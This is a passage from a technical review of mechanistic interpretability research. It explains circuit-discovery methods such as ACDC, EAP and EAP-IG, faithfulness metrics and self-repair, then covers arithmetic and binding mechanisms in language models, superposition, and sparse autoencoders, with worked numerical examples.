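should be small. Removing one of the two identical circuits leaves nothing of a circuit that consists only of it, but leaves the whole model working. There are too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched head by head for the worst case, they found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore incomplete in ways that nobody had explained.

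Minimality requires every head to matter in at least one setting. For each head $v$ there should be a set $K$ such that removing $v$ after $K$ makes a difference:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

Every head in the circuit passed, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the model's score. The researchers chose $K$ to bring out each head's effect, so this is a lenient test.

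### ACDC

Finding the circuit by hand took many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this patching. A researcher still has to choose the task, the prompts and the components to study. ACDC treats these components as nodes in a graph $G$, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another.

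The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each node it temporarily replaces one incoming edge with its activation from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the output probabilities move from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $H$ is the current graph and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the graph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge permanently when

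$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. ACDC tests each edge in the graph left by earlier removals, so it accounts for some interactions between edges, but the result can depend on the order of the tests, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one case.

ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges when tested on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had found all 68 edges by hand, and the edges included all five types of component in the manual circuit. On the indirect-object task, however, ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small, and it always missed them when it optimised the logit difference instead of the KL divergence. Its performance also varied a lot with the metric and the corrupted prompts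 used.

ACDC returns a diagram, but someone still has to work out what each node does. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls this the major downside of automated methods. Attribution graphs later addressed the problem by making each node a learned feature with a readable label.

### Estimating patches with gradients

ACDC runs the model once per edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP layers. Attribution patching avoids most of this cost by estimating the effect of a patch from the slope of the metric $m$ at the clean activation:

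$$m(e_{\text{corrupted}})-m(e_{\text{clean}})\approx(e_{\text{corrupted}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

If an activation falls by 2 under corruption and the metric rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect on the metric is −1. One run on each prompt gives the activation differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used these estimates to score every edge and kept the edges with the largest absolute scores. This method is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

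EAP's estimates for individual edges are poor. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects ($R^2=0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Yet EAP recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, because it only needs to rank the important edges above the rest. Syed and colleagues also warn that the manual circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy test. They got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

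EAP is least accurate where the metric is flat. Suppose the logit difference rises by 3 for each unit of activation up to 1 and then stays at 3. If the clean activation is 2 and the corrupted one is 0, actually patching the edge lowers the logit difference by 3. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed averaging the gradient over $m$ steps between the clean and corrupted prompts. With $m=5$, the steps in this example fall at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the gradients are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.2, and multiplying it by the activation change of −2 gives an estimated effect of −2.4, much closer to the true −3.

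This method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The example moves a single activation to keep the arithmetic short. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, and for an edge from $u$ to $v$ it computes

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on them, and $z_v$ is the receiver's input. The loss $L$ can be the metric with its sign reversed. With five steps, EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP, still far less than testing every edge. It can also use the KL divergence, which doesn't work for EAP because its gradient at the clean prompt is always zero.

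Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, though circuits based on real patching sometimes beat both. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can share most of its nodes with a manual circuit and still be less faithful, which casts doubt on studies that judge methods by overlap alone. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all these gradient methods need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. Such a prompt is easy to write for the indirect-object task but much harder for a page of ordinary prose.

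### A score that moves with the method

The indirect-object circuit's 87% score depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the same circuit scored much higher when they ablated the edges outside it instead of whole heads. The median was well above 100% when they also followed the token positions in Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average, or when they ablated at every token position.

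The score even depends on whether we average before or after taking the ratio. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, the ratio of the averages is $2.25/2.5=90\%$, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 150%, is 112.5%. In the real experiment, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

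Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, but they don't conclude that faithfulness is meaningless. They illustrate their argument with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the transformer carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Swapping in an activation from another input preserves this information, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas setting the activation to zero destroys the information and makes the edge seem essential.

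Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by substituting activations from other inputs, and their algorithms did not fully recover it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the definition and the search, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. The objection therefore applies mostly to vague claims. A faithfulness score is informative if researchers report the prompts, the ablation and the metric with it, and if they test an edge circuit by ablating edges. The wide variation between prompts is harder to answer, because specifying the method doesn't reduce it.

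### Other heads step in

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and other heads, the backup name movers, wrote more strongly in favour of the correct name. From the small drop alone, the researchers would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. They guessed that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might train it to work with parts missing.

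Dropout can't fully explain this compensation, because *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer can make another compensate even in language models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes when they removed single heads on ordinary training text. They traced it partly to the rescaling of the residual stream before the unembedding. If removing a head reduces the stream's norm, the rescaling enlarges every remaining contribution. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel once the head is gone.

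Path patching is less vulnerable to self-repair because it freezes the other heads while it measures the sender's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also found that self-repair is imperfect on average, so ablation still detects part of what a head does. But the amount of self-repair varies greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrects, so no fixed adjustment would correct the ablation scores.

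### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms whose steps matched the network's activations under intervention. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the same network.

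Completeness tests can rule out some rival explanations. If the model runs two circuits, damaging one shows that any explanation omitting the other is incomplete. But these tests can't distinguish between two algorithms that match the same activations. Méloux and colleagues refer to a stricter framework in which an explanation has to satisfy several complementary criteria. That would narrow the candidates, but not necessarily to one. Nobody can list every candidate explanation in a language model, so it is unknown how many rivals the indirect-object circuit has.

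A task sometimes has several circuits because it contains several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from different versions of the same task can share few edges and perform poorly on each other's prompts. Its method groups prompts that the model seems to process alike, then finds one circuit per group. Multiple mechanisms might explain some of the variation between prompts that Miller and colleagues observed, but the groups are only hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ.

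### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Circuits can be scored in many ways, so a new method could look better simply because its inventors chose a favourable test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed the prompts, corrupted prompts and scoring rules for four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

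A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark calculates the faithfulness $f$ of each as the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, where 0 is the score of a model with everything ablated and 1 is the score of the full model. One of the two main scores is the circuit-model distance,

$$\text{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

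where $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges. Lower is better. The other score, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under $f$ itself and rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model.

| CMD by method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
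|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | too much memory |

EAP-IG was the best method on average, although plain EAP beat it on the harder science questions. Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, considering that EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. It also tests each edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together can differ from the sum of the individual effects. The choice of ablation mattered here too. When EAP used mean ablation to find the GPT-2 circuit, its score worsened from 0.03 to 0.29,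 because the benchmark tests circuits with activations from corrupted prompts.

These scores depend little on how well small circuits perform. CMD weights all proportions of edges equally, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would still score less than 0.04. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges, and people would struggle to understand much larger ones.

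A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. The best method was supervised and used a proposed algorithm for the task to learn directions in activation space. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, did no better than the raw dimensions of the activation vector. In tests of the answer variable on the easier science questions in Gemma-2 2B, interventions had the predicted result an average of 70% of the time across layers with sparse-autoencoder features, 82% with selected raw dimensions, and 88% with the supervised method.

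The benchmark became the basis of a competition later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining the results of several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable.

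## Operations that language models reuse: copying, binding and arithmetic, 2023 to 2026

A circuit found in one task is more useful if its parts do the same job in other tasks. Induction heads suggest that some parts do, since they continue repeated text and also help GPT-2 small find the indirect object. Arithmetic allows a stricter test because mathematicians know many methods of addition, and researchers can check a model's activations against the steps of each one.

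### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like the hours on a 113-hour clock. They worked out from its weights and activations that it adds by rotation.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The two turns add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. The network doesn't store angles. Its embedding matrix gives the cosine and sine of each number's angle, and the attention and MLP layers combine them using the standard identities:

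$$\cos(210^\circ+240^\circ)=\cos210^\circ\cos240^\circ-\sin210^\circ\sin240^\circ=0.43-0.43=0$$

$$\sin(210^\circ+240^\circ)=\sin210^\circ\cos240^\circ+\cos210^\circ\sin240^\circ=0.25+0.75=1$$

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90°, the position of hour 3. The output weights then score each hour by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. Hour 3 scores 1, hours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and hour 9 scores −1. Hour 3 leads only narrowly, so the network uses several circles, each with a different angle per hour. On a second circle, with 150° per hour, hours 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, hour 3 scores 2 and no other hour scores more than 1.

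The trained network uses five circles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the logit of each answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}$$

This expression explains 95% of the variance in the logits. The neurons also fit the account, since 433 of the 512 each respond almost entirely to one frequency. The loss rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal was slightly harmful.

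The network also shows that performance can jump well after the mechanism behind it begins to form. It was trained on only 30% of the possible sums and first memorised them. The rotation circuit then formed gradually, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers. The main evidence about induction heads in large models is also a jump in performance, so its timing could mislead.

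In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues described small transformers that, instead of rotating, in effect average the two points on the circle. The midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 225°, and doubling that angle gives 450° again. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these different circuits implement a single, more abstract algorithm. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights of a two-layer network determine which frequencies, and therefore which circles, it ends up with.

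### Numbers on a helix

Nanda's network did only modular addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same method in three models trained on general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

They propose that these models represent a number $a$ by nine quantities, namely $a$ itself and a cosine and sine for each of four periods:

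$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad T\in\{2,5,10,100\}$$

A line combined with a circle makes a helix. On circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, the number 17 is at positions 1, 2, 7 and 17 respectively. These periods suit decimal numbers because the circle of period 10 gives the last digit and the circle of period 2 separates odd from even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching the first number's activation into a prompt with a different first number. At the best layer, the full activation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. A version reconstructed from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, and a generic nine-number summary of the activation raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

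GPT-J adds two numbers in three stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for the middle stage's inputs and output, but they couldn't isolate the calculation itself, which they suspect uses the same trigonometric identities as Nanda's network. They say rotation may be only one of several methods that a model combines, since the sum's helix had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

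### A collection of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They describe a "bag of heuristics" in which each important neuron follows a simple rule and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit it. They too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and covered subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition.

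On the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder. None of them calculates 158, but many of them raise its logit at once. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

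Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to rules they had defined by inspection. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. On average, more rule neurons applied to the prompts that the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had expected errors where too few rules applied. On the prompts it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

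The two accounts can both be true because Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the signals that neurons take as input, while Nikankin and colleagues describe when each neuron fires. A neuron that takes the circle of period 10 as input might fire for every sum that ends in 4, which an observer would record as a rule about remainders. For 6 + 8, that neuron would raise the scores of 4, 14, 24 and so on. Another neuron would raise the scores of all numbers from 10 to 19, so only 14 would get a higher score from both.

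Researchers still disagree about how the neurons fit together. Nikankin and colleagues think the rules are unrelated and that Fourier features (the circles) are only part of the mechanism. But if a model adds by rotation, neurons with the same period should work as a group, and their outputs should add up to the correct point on the circle for that period. Testing this requires studying the neurons in groups as well as individually.

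### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such groups in Llama-3.1-8B while studying questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Although it represents months on a circle, it does not find the answer by moving six places round that circle.

The researchers first looked for where the model combines the two inputs. They trained a procedure to find a small part of the residual stream that carries one variable, such as the starting month, and then swapped only that part between prompts. For example, putting the starting month from a question about October into "two months after April" should give December. These swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18, but for months the success rate was about 80 percentage points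 lower just after it, so this layer seems to turn the inputs into their sum.

The researchers then moved the model's internal signal for the sum between tasks. When they put the signal from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The signal from "six months after August" made the model complete an addition prompt with 14, or sometimes 114, which might happen if the signal contained the last two digits but no hundreds digit. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt, so the model hadn't yet reduced the sum to a month at this point.

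This also explains some of the model's mistakes. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patched addition prompt still gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. How it makes the conversion is unknown.

In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the addition there. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off every other neuron in that MLP layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 include all the neurons that matter for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that matter for hours. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, describes each group as solving its own small problem,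 which is to find the sum's remainder after division by the group's period. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 on the circle of period 2, 4 on the circle of period 5 (from 1 + 3), and 4 on the circle of period 10.

Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle. The 28 neurons are therefore related, although each could pass for a heuristic on its own. Llama's gated neurons may also perform part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate, because a gated neuron multiplies two readings and the trigonometric identities are built from products. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds to the starting month or hour and the other to the number added. On plain sums, however, both readings respond to both numbers.

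The steering evidence is weaker than the patching evidence. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by moving the sum to a new position on the circles, but only when they enlarged the signal tenfold, which is why Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The experiments also cover only one model and include no questions that count backwards. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *The Shape of Addition*) attribute errors in sums of more than two numbers to internal noise that pushes a continuous carry signal over a threshold.

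### Keeping track of what belongs to whom

When a text describes two people, a language model also has to track which fact belongs to which person. Feng and Steinhardt studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). In a typical passage, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. A model could represent both people and both countries and still answer "Paris" if it failed to link Bob to Thailand.

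Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a label, which they call a binding identifier, to the activations at each position. "Alice" and "France" get matching labels for the first pair, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get labels for the second. To answer the question, the model looks for the country whose label matches Bob's. In simplified form, the activation at a name or country in pair $k$ is

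$$\text{activation}=\text{content}+\text{label}_k$$

If this is correct, an experimenter should be able to change the label without changing the content. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over many passages. When they used this difference to swap the labels on the two countries, the model answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels on the names as well restored the original answers. Changing the positions that the model assigned to the activations had little effect, so the label isn't simply a place in the text.

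Binding gets harder when characters hold different beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories and asked what a character believes a container holds. In one story, a character fills a bottle with beer and another fills a cup with coffee. The researchers propose that the model answers with a two-step search, which they call a lookback. The model labels characters, objects and contents by order of appearance, and stores the labels of the character and object alongside the contents. It then uses the character and object in the question to find the label of the right contents, and uses that label to find the word itself.

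Each step resembles an induction head, except that attention matches labels instead of tokens. Prakash and colleagues tested the steps by exchanging the labels between stories, and the answers changed as predicted. If the text says that one character can see the other, the model does another lookup to fetch what the observed character did. All of this evidence comes from templated stories with two characters and two objects, so it isn't clear how well the mechanism would work on a novel.

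### A whole task in one vector

A list of word pairs such as "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" tells a model to give the opposite of the last word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues asked how the instruction gets from the examples to the last position. They found a small set of attention heads that carry it, averaged each head's output over many lists for the same task, and added the averages together:

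$$v_{\text{task}}=\sum_{h\in A}\bar{a}_h^{\,\text{task}}$$

Here $A$ is the set of heads and $\bar{a}_h^{\,\text{task}}$ is the average output of head $h$. Adding the antonym vector to the residual stream in a middle layer made the model produce opposites without any examples, both in lists and in ordinary sentences. For some tasks, adding and subtracting the vectors produced a vector that worked for a combined task.

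A function vector specifies an operation, such as finding an antonym, but doesn't reveal how later layers find the opposite of "fast". The vector often contains information about which words are possible outputs. Todd and colleagues found that a vector built from that information alone didn't reproduce the effect, so a function vector does more than list likely answers.

### The same algorithm in different heads

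*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) provides the best-known evidence of reuse between language tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared the circuit for the indirect-object task with the circuit for a task in which GPT-2 medium reads a list of objects and their colours and has to name the colour of one of them. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. The model was right only 49.6% of the time on the colour task, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the indirect-object circuit. This intervention is better evidence of reuse than the overlap, because two circuits can share a head that does a different job in each.

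Different heads can carry out the same algorithm at different points in a model's training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through training in the Pythia models, which each have 154 saved snapshots. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model performed the task as well as before.

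Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm had changed by measuring how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types of head. The name movers and the heads that make repeated names less likely accounted for more than 70% of the effect on the output, and most other scores were above 50%. The scores stayed stable after the circuit formed and were also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

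The match wasn't perfect. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, unlike the larger models. Heads that lower the logit of a repeated name hurt performance in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they act mostly on the wrong name. The test also somewhat favors finding a match, because Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm at the end of training and then looked for its steps in earlier snapshots. They could confirm that those steps were present but could have missed a different mechanism that produced the rest of the effect. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

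### Who decides what counts as one operation

Copying, matching, inhibition, binding and addition could be early entries in the growing library of primitives that Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) call for in *Position*. For each primitive, the library would include simple tasks that require it, the known mechanisms that implement it, and ablations that test its role. Researchers would then study how models combine primitives into longer procedures. The paper describes current findings as "largely fragmented" and leaves open whether a large algorithm, such as a learning method that runs inside a transformer, should count as a primitive or as a combination of smaller ones.

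The results of the arithmetic studies depend heavily on the categories and thresholds researchers chose. Nikankin and colleagues treated the four operators as four circuits because about 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it. Feucht and colleagues found one mechanism behind four tasks, but all four were forms of addition. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined their rule types, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was above 60%. Feucht and colleagues' figure of 28 also depends on a threshold, which they suspect excluded some neurons with long periods.

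Moving an intermediate result from one task to another is a less arbitrary test. If the sum from "6 + 8 =" works in a question about months, the later layers can use the two sums interchangeably. The addition module passes this test in both directions, though not on every prompt. A shared head or a similar activation pattern is weaker evidence. The test still requires some human judgement, because someone has to guess which intermediate result to move.

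Nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour the known primitives cover, and even the well-studied ones are only partly understood. According to Tigges and colleagues, nobody has characterised what name movers do across ordinary text. The helix did worse than a generic summary of the same size on three of the five other numerical tasks that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, including multiplication by 1.5. All of these arithmetic results come from models that process a number such as 226 as one token. Gemma-2-9B splits it into three digits and must need a further procedure to combine them.

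## Superposition and learned features, 2022 to 2025

Each of the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B has a function that a person can describe, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A circuit diagram that includes this neuron doesn't show which of the four matters.

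Many researchers therefore stopped treating the neuron as the unit of computation and looked for other directions in activation space. They expected such directions to exist because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Some researchers later argued that superposition was the wrong explanation, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for treating neurons as the unit again.

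### Five features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues had proposed superposition after looking at a few neurons in a vision network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to watch it happen. Each network receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to recover the original:

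$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that the network assigns to feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

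When five features are always active and the network has only two dimensions to represent them, it gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the other three. If the features are instead equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, the network represents all five, with directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with an overlap of $\cos72^\circ=0.31$, and the others are 144° apart, with an overlap of −0.81.

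Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and that all directions have length 1. Before the biases and the ReLU, the five outputs are

$$1,\quad 0.31,\quad -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

The ReLU removes the negative values, but features 2 and 5 still seem slightly active, which is called interference. A bias of −0.31 removes the interference but also lowers the correct output to 0.69. Trained networks offset this reduction by making the direction vectors longer.

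The scheme works badly when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the output for each is only $1-0.81=0.19$, while the output for feature 2, which is absent, is $0.31+0.31=0.62$. When each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active on only about 2% of inputs. If each were active half the time, this would happen on 81% of inputs. Sparsity therefore lets the network represent three extra features with only occasional errors. The ReLU also helps by filtering out part of the interference. Elhage and colleagues explain that a network without it never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

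The arrangement of features varies with the setting. Networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions often stored features in opposite pairs, two per dimension, and sometimes in triangles or tetrahedra. These experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks. Real models have many more dimensions, so they can fit many more directions with much smaller overlaps.

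### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, two features can have perpendicular directions that each lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the layer has a dimension for each feature. Rotating the axes to match the feature directions would separate the features.

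The training objective can also favour polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token perfectly, but in the other three contexts it can do no better than give each of three tokens a probability of one third. Its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln3\approx0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can give the correct token a probability of one half in every context, which lowers the average loss to $\ln2\approx0.69$.

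Bricken and colleagues had hoped to train language models without superposition. They even tried models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They concluded that it was better to train models normally and extract their features afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation vector $x$ from the language model, its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from these numbers:

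$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i,\qquad \hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and together the directions form the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises total activation, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The second term is needed because a dictionary with more features than dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in many ways. In the pentagon, the vector for feature 1 equals both $1\cdot d_1$ and $1.62\,d_2+1.62\,d_5$. The first has a total activation of 1 and the second 3.24, so the penalty selects the single feature.

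Nobody specifies the SAE's features in advance. People, or other language models, label the features afterwards based on the texts that activate them.

### Arabic script in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis covers one with 4,096.

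One of these features fires on Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. No neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. In the text that Bricken and colleagues examined, removing the feature's contribution made every Arabic-script token less likely. The SAE's training did not use the effects of its features on the model's output, so this is good evidence that the model uses the feature.

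They had picked that feature because it was easy to check, so they also rated randomly chosen ones. An annotator from the team scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The annotator read texts from the whole range of activation strengths, since many polysemantic neurons look consistent in the texts that activate them most. The median score was 12 for features, meaning a confident, specific explanation, and 0 for neurons, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. Features were less consistent at low activations, and the sample was small, at 162 features and neurons.

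An automated test covered more features. Claude explained each feature based on its activations, then judged whether the feature would promote a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) next tested whether the method would work on a model in public use. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

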